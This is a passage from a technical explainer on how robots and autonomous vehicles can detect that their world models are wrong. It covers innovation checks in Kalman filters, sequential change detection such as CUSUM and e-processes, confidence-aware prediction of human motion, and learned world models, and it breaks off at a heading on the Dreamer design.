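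Such a model could add a separate state for the pacing person, with 60 percent of steps to the left. But it adds a state only when the existing ones predict the data badly. It would not add one for the car that learned its tyre friction on a long climb, because the car's flat-road model predicted every stop on the climb correctly.

A growing model can also add states that correspond to nothing real. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two groups, each with a lopsided distribution, and fitted a model that could use any number of symmetrical, bell-shaped groups. As the data increased, the model used more of these groups to approximate the two lopsided shapes. With 10,000 data points, a typical fit had many small groups that obscured the two real ones. It described the overall distribution well, but it would have misled a planner that treated each group as a separate kind of pedestrian. Using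 the coarsened posterior instead gave two groups.

Richer models usually need more computing, and they need more data because each possibility starts with a smaller share of the probability. Miller and Dunson warn that the computation needed for models without a fixed size can grow rapidly with the sample. The pedestrian planner took 18 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor with 100 particles and 100 candidate manoeuvres, and 89 milliseconds with 500 particles and 400 manoeuvres. The limit is 100 milliseconds for a car that replans ten times a second. Jewson notes that even very complex models can be misspecified.

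A system could abandon its model when the model fails, instead of enlarging it in advance. Halpern and colleagues describe a decision-maker that keeps a second set of beliefs in reserve for when something happens that every current hypothesis rules out. In their cobra example, the governor switches to a reserve model that includes breeding, and withdraws the bounty. The switch works because Halpern and colleagues put a correct model in reserve.

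They also consider a decision-maker who knows that its list may be incomplete but not what is missing. It gives each action a probability ξ of producing something inexplicable and gives that event a value v*. The value of the action is then

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its value if the current beliefs hold)

This puts a catch-all into the planning as well as the belief. A designer could set v* very low for a robot near people to steer it away from actions whose results it might not be able to predict. But ξ and v* are guesses about the unknown, and the formula gives no way to check them.

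The robot watching the two doors would never switch to reserve beliefs, because hypothesis A gives every step at least a 20 percent chance and so rules nothing out. Somebody must decide how improbable the evidence has to become before the robot abandons its model.

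## How can a system notice during operation that its model is wrong?

The robot in the room with two doors became nearly certain of door A from 50 steps that fitted that hypothesis badly. It could have measured the mismatch without considering door B. The door A hypothesis predicts 40 left steps, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8. The robot observed only 30, which is about 3.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

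Statisticians call this kind of comparison a predictive check. It needs no list of alternatives, so it can reveal a cause that nobody thought to include in the model. But somebody still has to decide how large a mismatch should raise an alarm and how many false alarms are acceptable.

### The usual check in a filter

Many robots and vehicles track position and speed with a Kalman filter, a Bayesian filter for quantities that vary continuously and have normally distributed noise. Before each sensor reading arrives, the filter predicts its value and the variance S of that prediction, which combines uncertainty about the state with sensor noise. The difference ν between the reading and the prediction is the prediction error, or innovation. The standard check is the normalised innovation squared:

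NIS = ν² / S

For m sensor values at once, S becomes a matrix and the formula becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) explains that if the model is correct, the result follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so its average is m. With a correct model and a single sensor value, the result exceeds 3.84 about one time in 20 and 10.8 about one time in 1,000.

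Suppose a robot predicts its distance from a wall with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The variance of the difference between reading and prediction, S, is then 9 + 16 = 25. A reading 15 centimetres from the prediction gives 225/25 = 9. If the model is correct, a value at least that large occurs about once in 370 readings. The step count in the two-door room gives 3.5², or about 12, which is above the one-in-1,000 threshold.

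*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the innovation requires only the observations, so engineers can use it during operation. The error in the estimated state would be a more direct check, but calculating it requires the true state.

A similar check works with cameras. The aircraft landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) locates known points in an image and looks for a camera position that fits them. On ordinary images, the remaining errors closely followed the chi-square distribution. The check also reliably detected artificially misplaced points that no camera position could fit. It would therefore miss points that had all shifted in a way that fits a different camera position.

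Many filters discard any reading with a large NIS, which engineers call gating. This protects the estimate from outliers but distorts the NIS check if it uses only the accepted readings. Under a formula that Or derives, a gate that accepts 95 percent of a single sensor's readings lowers the average NIS of a perfect filter from 1 to 0.76. If the real prediction errors are one and a half times as large as the filter expects, the average is 2.25 over all readings but 1.01 over the accepted ones, which is close to the average for a perfect filter without gating. The error can still be detected from the share of rejected readings, which rises from 5 to 19 percent.

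### Adding up weak evidence

If a robot checks ten readings a second and flags any so extreme that its model expects it only once in 1,000 readings, it will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds, even with a perfect model. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses small, persistent errors. Sequential tests can find these errors because they add up evidence over time.

One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. The designer specifies f, the distribution of prediction errors in normal operation, and g, the distribution to expect when something has gone wrong. After each error ε, the monitor calculates

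Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ln[g(εₜ) / f(εₜ)])

In normal operation the logarithm is negative on average, so C stays near zero. After the change it is positive on average, and C rises until it reaches the alarm threshold. Because C cannot fall below zero, a long period of normal operation does not build up a deficit that later evidence would have to cancel.

The usual guarantee for CUSUM concerns the average time to a false alarm. At ten readings a second, an average of 10,000 readings means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, warn that the average can look good even when early false alarms are frequent, if the remaining runs last long enough.

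A stronger guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe monitors that provide it by working like a gambler who bets against the model. The gambler's wealth W starts at 1, and each new observation x multiplies it by a payoff e(x):

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × e(xₜ)

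The payoffs can depend on everything observed so far, but their average must be at most 1 if the model is right. The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth, W, reaches 1/α. Under a correct model, the chance that this ever happens is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. This holds because no strategy can raise the gambler's average wealth above 1, even by choosing when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, which happens with probability p. The average wealth is then at least p/α, so p can't exceed α.

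For the two doors, the payoff for each step can be its probability for someone who goes left 60 percent of the time, divided by its probability under door A. A left step then multiplies the wealth by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and a right step multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The bet is fair because the average payoff under A is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. After 30 left steps and 20 right steps, the wealth is about 187, which is enough for an alarm at α = 0.01 (threshold 100) but not at α = 0.001 (threshold 1,000). At the same rate of growth, the wealth would reach 1,000 after about 66 steps in total.

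This bet tests only hypothesis A. To test the robot's whole model, the monitor can run a second bet against hypothesis B and raise an alarm when the smaller of the two wealths reaches 1/α. The smaller wealth is an e-process. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) defines an e-process as a quantity whose average is at most 1 at any stopping time, whichever hypothesis in the model is true. Here the bet against A has the smaller wealth, so the alarm comes no later than it would with that bet alone.

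Nobody would know the 60 percent figure in advance, so the usual solution is to divide the starting wealth among many bets. Kazlauskaite's monitor for physical simulations uses 156 bets, each for a different pattern and size of error. The logarithm of its total wealth is at most ln 156, or about 5, below that of the best single bet.

Conformal martingales work without a probability model of the observations. They give each observation a score, such as the size of its prediction error, and calculate the fraction p of scores so far that are lower. If the scores were equally likely to come in any order, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1 + η(p − ½), with a positive η, is then fair, and the bettor's wealth tends to grow if the errors become larger. This method detects a change in the errors, but not a model that was equally wrong from the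 start. For example, it would find no change if the person had paced in the same way ever since monitoring began.

Newer versions address two weaknesses of this method. After a change, the new scores join the old ones and begin to look normal, so Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, compare each score with a fixed reference set. The monitor can also lose wealth on its bets during a long normal period and then has to win it back, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that this can make the delay of older methods grow in proportion to the length of that period. Both papers avoid this by starting new bets at every step. In tests on simulated data and altered photographs, where changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, Liu and colleagues' method detected them two to five times faster than earlier methods.

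### How far does a car travel before the alarm?

The logarithm of a well-chosen bet's wealth grows on average by the KL divergence between the real distribution of the observations and the one the model predicts. Reaching 1/α therefore takes about

ln(1/α) / KL steps

For normally distributed errors with a constant bias of b standard deviations, the KL divergence is b²/2. At α = 0.001, ln(1/α) is 6.9. With ten independent readings a second, the delays are:

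| Unmodelled bias | KL per reading | Readings before the alarm | Distance at 20 m/s (45 mph) | Distance at 30 m/s (67 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 55 | 110 m | 165 m |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 14 | 28 m | 42 m |
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 4 | 8 m | 12 m |

On a flat road, the car in the braking example needed 41 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The alarm for the smallest bias comes only after the car has travelled more than twice that far. Halving the bias quadruples the delay. A faster sensor would shorten the delay, but only if the extra readings have independent errors. Readings affected by the same glare provide less evidence than the formula assumes, and treating them as independent also invalidates the false-alarm guarantee.

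These figures are favourable because they assume that the size of the bias is known and that the monitor starts betting when the bias begins. Dividing the wealth among 156 bets could add up to 40 readings to the delay for the smallest bias. An unknown starting time adds more. Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, its extra delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. After an hour of normal driving, or 36,000 readings, that logarithm is 10.5, which adds about 84 readings for the smallest bias. The car would then travel roughly 280 metres before the alarm. CUSUM avoids this growth by allowing occasional false alarms.

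Slowly growing errors can be harder to detect because a filter keeps adjusting its estimate to the bad readings, which keeps each prediction error small. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier check for fake satellite-navigation signals that took 15 seconds to detect an attack shifting the apparent position by 5 metres per second. By then, the position would have been about 75 metres off. Satellite-navigation researchers therefore calculate which rate of drift would be worst for a given filter, according to *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026).

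### Errors that leave nothing to detect

Suppose a robot's only distance sensor always reads 20 centimetres too long. The filter then places the wall 20 centimetres too far away. When the robot drives forward one metre, the reading falls by one metre, as predicted, so the prediction errors look normal until the robot hits the wall. The estimated distance has absorbed the offset, just as the friction estimate absorbed the slope in the braking example. The KL divergence is zero, so further readings will never provide evidence against the model. A second sensor without the same offset would expose the error.

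A parameter may also compensate for most of the effect of a missing cause but leave a faint pattern in the errors. Kazlauskaite studied this in three simulated physical problems, including the flow of an ice stream. A common test that checks only the overall size of the errors accepted models that gave materially wrong answers. Tests for spatial patterns in the errors rejected these models, and the e-process needed only a fraction of the observations to do so. The false-alarm guarantee holds exactly only if the model was fitted to data not used in the test, because fitting removes some of the mismatch from the data it uses.

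A monitor can also miss an error that averages out. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, a robot moves left or right along a line, and its model gives every move a 75 percent chance of success. The model omits a wind that raises the chance to 95 percent for moves to the right and lowers it to 55 percent for moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 75 percent of its moves succeed, as predicted, so a monitor that counts only successes will not detect the error. A monitor that also tracks direction could raise an alarm at α = 0.001 after about 58 moves.

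Designers often allow a tolerance so that small, harmless errors don't trigger alarms. The model in the wind example accepts any success rate between 65 and 85 percent. When the effect of the wind is measured against the nearest accepted rates, each move provides much less evidence of an error, and the delay before detection rises from about 58 moves to about 192. Too much tolerance can hide an error completely. If the robot watching the two doors allowed the person to change destination at every step, any frequency of left steps between 20 and 80 percent would fit its model, and the person pacing at 60 percent would never set off the alarm.

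Other missing causes affect only actions that the system hasn't tried. Suppose a car is cruising at a steady 20 m/s on a road that has just iced over, and it has no sensor that can detect ice. Its model assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5, but the real value is 0.1. The car's speed and position still match the predictions, because cruising uses very little of the available grip. Braking at less than about 1 m/s² wouldn't reveal the ice either, since even the icy road provides that much grip. But the car now needs about 204 metres to stop instead of 41.

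No passive test can solve this problem. If the observations have the same distribution with and without the ice, any rule based on them is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases. A monitor with a false-alarm probability below 0.001 therefore has a probability below 0.001 of detecting the ice. Kurečka and colleagues accordingly call a model correct if its predictions hold after every sequence of events that can actually occur. To learn more, the car has to brake harder somewhere safe or get the information from another source.

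### Finding out what is missing

An alarm shows that the model and the data disagree, but it does not identify the cause. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists a poor model, an unreliable state estimator and incorrect timing as possible reasons for large prediction errors. Kazlauskaite's monitor can report which pattern of error accumulated the most wealth, but different physical causes can produce the same pattern. The wheel-spin check that stopped the Cruise robotaxi also could not identify the cause of the disagreement it detected.

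The controller in *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) calculates the prediction error at every step, which takes little computing, and less often runs a diagnosis that takes more. The diagnosis examines whether the errors persist, how they are correlated over time, and whether recent motion was varied enough to be informative. It also tests whether changing the model's parameters improves predictions on data set aside for testing. An improvement does not prove that the parameters were the problem. In the braking example, a higher friction estimate would have improved these predictions on the climb, although the real cause was the slope.

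### How well do monitors work on vehicles and robots?

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitored software that forecasts the paths of other road users. They artificially altered some paths in recorded traffic so that they knew exactly when each change began. Even in ordinary traffic, the forecast errors switched between a low and a high level, so a single alarm threshold reacts too slowly in some places and is too sensitive in others. Their version of CUSUM adapts its threshold to the current level. In simulated driving sequences, it detected changes after 11 to 13 steps on average and raised a false alarm every 2,200 to 3,000 steps, which would be every four or five minutes at ten steps a second.

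This monitor had a description of the errors to expect after the change. In another test, removing that description increased the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps. The monitor must also wait to score each forecast, because the complete error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later.

A newer monitor in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) examines pairs of successive errors. The artificial changes moved the recorded paths by about half a metre on average but raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. When set to catch 95 percent of the altered cases, the monitor also flagged 24 percent of normal cases on highways, 31 percent in mixed urban traffic and 39 percent in dense urban traffic. The earlier monitor flagged 36 to 51 percent of normal cases. The paper gives a delay of 17.5 steps for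 the new monitor, but this is hard to reconcile with the algorithm it describes, which processes errors in blocks of 50 and can raise an alarm only at the end of a block.

Failure alarms for robot arms involve a similar trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for uncertain actions. An alarm that required both scores to be high detected 91 percent of failures, while one that required only one high score detected every failure but very often went off during successful runs.

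Designers commonly set such thresholds using a sample of successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that conformal calibration can then limit the false-alarm rate on new successful runs, provided they are interchangeable with the earlier ones. That condition can easily fail when the robot's task changes. In simulations reported in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), one monitor with a threshold chosen for a 5 percent false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5 percent on tasks it had not been trained on.

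Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether acting on the alarms was worthwhile. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress. With one of the two robot controllers tested, it detected 87.9 percent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping then saved 87 steps, a benefit they valued at about 0.09 of a reset. They valued the loss from a false alarm at about 1.24 resets, because the arm had to restart a task that it would have completed. Since 14 percent of runs failed, acting on the alarms was worthwhile only if the monitor raised false alarms on no more than about 1 percent of successful runs, and its actual rate was 7.25 percent.

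Many of the alarms came too late to rescue the run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed runs from saved moments to see when they could still succeed. Only 14 of this controller's 66 failed runs had a moment from which simply continuing would succeed at least about half the time. In half of those 14 runs, the last such moment came by step 44. When a scripted recovery manoeuvre was also allowed, 34 runs were recoverable and the typical last moment moved to step 64, still long before the average alarm.

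These results depend on how often the robot fails. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only one failure in 1,000 runs, there would be about 82 false alarms for every correct one. On a weaker controller that failed in 34 percent of runs, one of the monitors did save time overall. The study was done in simulation and counted only delays and resets. If a failure could injure someone, a much higher rate of false alarms could be worthwhile, provided the alarm came early enough to prevent the injury.

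## Can a robot judge how far to trust its model of a person?

With an alarm, a robot can either trust its model or abandon it. When the model describes a person, the robot can also trust it less for a while and give the person more room. Fisac and colleagues had a small drone do this as it flew around a walking person. The drone inferred one extra number, the model confidence β, from how the person moved.

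### What β measures

β comes from the noisily rational model of behaviour. Written out in full, the probability of an action u is

P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ e^(βQ(u′))

where Q(u) is the value of the action and the sum covers every action u′ that the person could take. In the drone's model, the value of a step is minus the total distance the person would walk by taking that step and then going straight to their destination. A detour that adds a metre is therefore worth 1 less than a direct step. With β at zero every direction is equally likely, and with a large β the direct step is almost certain.

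Cognitive scientists interpret β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the robot's model fits the person's behaviour. Someone who walks round spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but the route looks inefficient to a robot that can't detect the coffee. A low β means that the robot's model explains the person's present behaviour badly, whatever the reason.

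This would change what the robot does in the room with two doors. If a step towards the person's door is worth 0 and a step away from it is worth −1, the fixed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the robot's model correspond to a β of about 1.4. The person pacing during a phone call takes 60 percent of their steps to the left. If the robot assumes that this person is walking to door A, a β of about 0.4 makes the 50 observed steps 187 times more probable than a β of 1.4 does. The robot would still wrongly believe that the person was walking to door A, but it would correctly expect 40 percent of their steps to go right, so it would wait instead of trying to pass.

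### One detour and eight direct steps

The robot infers β by applying Bayes' rule to each of the person's actions. Fisac and colleagues used about ten candidate values, because a continuous range would have been too slow to update in flight.

As a simplified example, suppose the robot considers only two values of β, assigning 99 percent probability to β = 10 and 1 percent to β = 0.05. The person can take either a direct step, worth 0, or a detour, worth −1.

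| | Probability of a direct step | Probability of a detour |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

When the person makes a detour, the weight for β = 10 is 0.99 × 0.000045, or about 0.000045, and the weight for β = 0.05 is 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.0049. Dividing the second weight by the total raises the robot's belief in the low value from 1 percent to about 99 percent, so after a single step it has almost no trust left in its model.

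Trust returns more slowly, because a direct step is only about twice as likely under the high value as under the low one. If the person walks straight on, the two values are almost equally probable after seven direct steps, and β = 10 becomes the more probable after the eighth. Returning to 99 percent takes 14 steps in total. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) calculates the delay in seconds for a similar model. A robot that begins 90 percent sure that a person is moving at random needs to see between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds of purposeful walking to become 90 percent sure of the opposite. It takes longest when the person keeps walking about 15 degrees off the expected line.

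A model can also fit a person well at one moment and badly the next, so Fisac and colleagues make the robot gradually forget. Between observations, they move its belief slightly towards equal probabilities for all the values of β. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write a rule of this kind as

belief before the next observation = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × starting belief

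If the starting belief is even and ε is 0.05, the robot in the example needs only five direct steps after the detour, instead of eight, to favour β = 10 again. But the same forgetting keeps its belief in β = 10 from ever rising above about 97 percent, however long the person walks straight.

### How low confidence changes the robot's path

The robot forecasts where the person will be by calculating the probability of each possible next step from each place they might have reached, and repeating this for several steps ahead. It averages the forecasts over the values of β, weighting each forecast by its belief in that value. In the example without forgetting, the robot initially puts the probability of a detour on the next step at about 0.5 percent. After the person makes one detour, it puts the probability of another at 48 percent.

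With its 1 percent limit on the chance of a collision, the drone planner therefore treats the space beside the direct route as free before the detour and as blocked afterwards. It also allows for the farthest the drone could stray from its planned path, a distance calculated in advance.

When the robot doesn't know the person's destination, it can infer the destination and β together. If one of the listed destinations explains the person's steps well, the robot becomes confident in that destination and forecasts a narrow path towards it. If none does, low values of β become more probable for every destination, and the forecast spreads out. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use falling confidence to decide when to re-estimate the rest of its model.

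A path can meet the 1 percent limit and still have a higher overall chance of collision, because the planner checks only the collision probability at the single most dangerous moment. An exact calculation would have to consider every route the person might take over the whole period, which is too slow to do in flight. If a path includes ten moments that each have a 0.9 percent chance of a collision, the planner accepts it, although the chance of a collision at some point along it could be anywhere from 0.9 to 9 percent.

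Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic. They argue that treating the moments as independent would be unrealistic and too cautious, since a person's position at one moment is closely related to their position at the next. They add that the drone keeps replanning, so it can change course as the estimated risk rises. Replanning helps less when the robot is slow, and their drone's planned speed was at most 0.25 metres per second, while the people around it walked at about 1 metre per second.

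### Sixteen people and a simulated drone

Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. In the first, people walked straight to a destination included in the robot's model. In the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the model. In the third, they walked in a triangle, to two destinations in the model and then back to the start, which the model did not include as a destination. A simulated drone then flew through the same space while the recordings played. It either inferred β or kept it fixed at 0.05 (low confidence in the model) or 10 (high confidence).

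| Setting | Smallest distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unmodelled spill | Greater when the drone inferred β | Shorter when the drone inferred β |
| Unmodelled destination | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when the drone inferred β |

Inferring β improved safety in only one of the two settings where the model was incomplete. In the other, it saved time without bringing the drone closer to the person. The people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone. People tend to step out of a robot's way, so the drone went without that help, but the test also didn't cover misunderstandings in which each side responds to the other.

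With the spill, the always-doubtful drone came closer to the person than the drone that inferred β, even though one would expect its constant caution to keep it farther away. Fisac and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is the predictions that a low β produces.

### Random steps and purposeful people

When β is near zero, the robot predicts that the person will wander. Random steps largely cancel out, so after 16 of them a wanderer is typically only about four step lengths from the start. Someone walking straight to an unlisted destination is 16 step lengths away. The robot's forecast spreads in every direction, but it can still be too short in the direction the person is walking.

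A probability threshold in the planner makes this worse. Under a model in which the person is equally likely to step left or right, the chance of seven steps in a row to the right is 1 in 128, or about 0.8 percent. A planner with a 1 percent threshold would treat the place those steps lead to as free. Yet we should expect seven steps in one direction from someone walking round an obstacle. Replanning restarts the forecast from the person's current position, but the forecast is still that they will start wandering from there.

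Bansal and colleagues avoid this by using probabilities only to decide which steps are possible. A step counts as possible if its probability is above a chosen threshold, and the robot keeps clear of every place the person could reach through a sequence of such steps. With a threshold of 0.2, a step to the right with probability 0.5 always counts as possible, so the place seven steps to the right stays in the forecast.

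Bansal and colleagues tested this with a person whom the robot expected to walk to one of two destinations, but who walked straight between them towards a third that was not in its model. An ordinary Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the positions straight ahead, and in simulation the robot hit the person. With the threshold, it went round them safely, and a real wheeled robot did the same with a volunteer. The researchers state without proof that the forecast includes every place the person could reach through likely steps, provided the robot's belief still classes those steps as likely. If the threshold is set too high, the forecast can again exclude the true path.

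Another objection is that β lets the robot expect a departure from the model but not predict which way the person will go, so the robot has to leave room on all sides. Nakamura and Bansal, for example, applied β to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts how nearby vehicles will accelerate and turn. When the network's forecasts fail, their method keeps the same average forecast and widens the spread around it, by a factor of nearly six at the lowest confidence they allowed. If a car unexpectedly turns left, the forecast widens equally to the left and right.

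Even so, the wider forecast can give a useful warning. Nakamura and Bansal chose two recorded scenes that such a network was likely to get wrong, and simulated a self-driving car approaching at 21 metres per second (47 mph). In one, another car made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With model confidence, the self-driving car detected the danger about 52 metres before the stop line and stopped comfortably. Without it, the car detected the danger only about 10 metres before the line and crashed, because it needed 22 metres to stop even at the simulation's maximum braking of 10 m/s².

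In the other scene, a car set off past a stop sign while the cars around it stayed put. The network had expected it to stay too, because the others did. The warnings came at about 48 metres with model confidence and 6 metres without. But the two scenes are weak evidence of how the method would perform in general, because Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest value of β by hand to work in both. They also did not measure how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

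### Drivers who make room, and drivers who don't

A car that guards against everything another driver could physically do may never merge. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) used the car's confidence in its model of the other driver to decide when it can safely expect cooperation.

Their model treats an encounter between two cars as a game with a leader and a follower. A follower plans around the other car, and a leader expects the other car to plan around them. The robot car infers the other driver's role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20, from that driver's recent movements. A separate safety monitor takes over the steering and braking when the other driver could otherwise force a collision. The monitor ignores manoeuvres that the model gives a probability of 0.001 or less.

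When β is high, the model rules out many manoeuvres and the robot car can move more freely. All the manoeuvres become about equally likely when β is low, so the monitor goes back to guarding against everything the other car can physically do. This answers the objection about random movement, because the monitor protects against the most extreme action the model has not ruled out instead of letting opposite actions cancel out.

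Tian and colleagues simulated a car merging into a roundabout, either with a driver who followed the rules of the game or with a distracted driver who held acceleration and steering constant. They also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed.

| What the monitor uses | Takeover rate, driver who fits the model | Takeover rate, distracted driver | Collisions, distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
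| Worst case at all times | 23.3 | 42.1 | 0% |
| Driver's role and β | 4.7 | 41.7 | 0% |
| Driver's role only | Not reported | 11.3 | 25% |
| β only | 24.7 | Not reported | Not reported |

When the other driver fitted the model, the monitor with the full method took over about a fifth as often as the worst-case version. It took over almost exactly as often as that version when the driver was distracted. Without β, the monitor kept predicting that the distracted driver would cooperate, and a quarter of the runs ended in a collision.

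The version in the last row had the reverse problem. It assumed that other drivers ignore the robot car. When a driver did make room for the car, their behaviour didn't fit the model, so confidence stayed low and the monitor took over about as often as if it had always assumed the worst. Inferring β kept the car safe but could not make up for a poor model of how people drive.

The evidence for safety comes from simulated drivers, and the distracted ones all drove in the same simple way. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters between real drivers. These drivers entered the worst-case monitor's unsafe zone more often than the smaller one their method produced. This supports their claim that the method reduces needless caution, but a replay can't show how either driver would have responded if the monitor had stepped in.

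### Keeping up with several people

The early versions were slow to compute because the original calculation goes through every combination of position, action, destination and β at every future step. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to several robots and people and demonstrated it with two robots and two people. According to *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the robots in such demonstrations had to move slowly because each forecast took so long.

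Lu and colleagues replace most of that work with random samples. Their program creates 8,192 simulated copies of a person, gives each copy a destination and a value of β drawn from the robot's current belief, and lets it walk. The forecast for each part of the room is the share of copies that reach it. The copies move independently, so a graphics processor can simulate them all at once.

Forecasting one person's movement over ten future steps took 0.008 seconds. That is roughly 300 times faster than plain Python code on an ordinary processor, and about 29 times faster than compiled code on the same processor, which is the fairer comparison. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, with five people and 21 possible destinations, the system updated everyone's forecast 11 times a second. With two people, fewer destinations and a different planner, it updated them 45 times a second while the robot drove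 at up to 1.1 metres per second.

Speed did not solve the problem of leaving space on all sides. With several people in the room, the combined forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious to move well. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that anyone the camera detected standing still would not move fast. This frees space but brings back a fixed assumption, which would be wrong if that person suddenly set off.

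They also observed near-misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. Some forecasts passed through obstacles. People often changed course in response to the robot, which the model doesn't represent. The paper gives no count of the near-misses and no comparison with a robot that kept β fixed. It is therefore stronger evidence that the method can run fast enough than that it makes robots safer.

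### When the person corrects the robot

In all these studies, the robot tries to keep out of a person's way. Bobu and colleagues instead used β for people who deliberately push a robot arm to change what it is doing. The danger here is that the robot learns the wrong lesson from the push. Suppose a person twists the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model includes only the cup's height above the table. The twist also changes the height a little, so a robot using an ordinary learning rule infers that the person wants a different height.

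Their robot estimates β from how much of the person's effort its model can explain. It first calculates the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about, such as height, by the same amount. Then it compares that push with the real one:

β = k / (2λ × (strength of the real push² − strength of the smallest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much the model assumes people dislike effort. Suppose the person pushes with a strength of 5. If a push of 4.9 straight down would have had the same effect on the height, the difference between the squared strengths is about 1, and the person was probably correcting the height. If a push of 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, so the estimate of β is about 24 times lower, and the person was probably trying to do something else.

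The robot turns this estimate into a probability that the correction concerns something in its model. To set up that conversion, Bobu and colleagues recorded corrections from 12 people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew which corrections the model could explain. The lower the probability, the less the robot learns from the correction, and at zero it learns nothing.

Another 12 people took part in the main study. In two of the tasks, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and left it out in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot that inferred β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push in full. When the model included the feature, inferring β made no significant difference.

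Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the robot that inferred β. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a twist protects what the robot already does well but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could instead stop and ask for clarification when β is low.

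Asking would not help when the wrong explanation fits well. In a separate experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot's model included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that nothing in its model explained the movements. From another, some people's routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and after one such route the robot was confident that the person was trying to protect the laptop. Its confidence fell again after routes that passed close to the laptop. Varied examples can therefore expose the mistake, but a model with more features needs more examples because it has more ways to explain each of them wrongly.

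β can also be low when the model includes the right feature. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula implied that they should lower it at once and keep it there. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot could not clearly identify the aim until it had combined all 12. From β alone, the robot can't tell whether it is missing something the person cares about or has the wrong idea of how people show what they want.

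## Can learned world models tell when they are wrong?

So far, a person has usually decided what goes into the robot's model, such as a list of destinations or a friction coefficient. That isn't practical for a robot that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Engineers instead train a neural network on recordings of the robot at work to predict from camera images what each action will lead to. Nobody chooses the hidden states of such a world model or can read through them to find out what is missing. Any warning that the model is wrong has to come from its own calculations or from comparing its predictions with what happens.

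### From camera images to imagined futures

Many world models follow a design called Dreamer. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe its main parts, which together do much the same work as a Bayesian filter:

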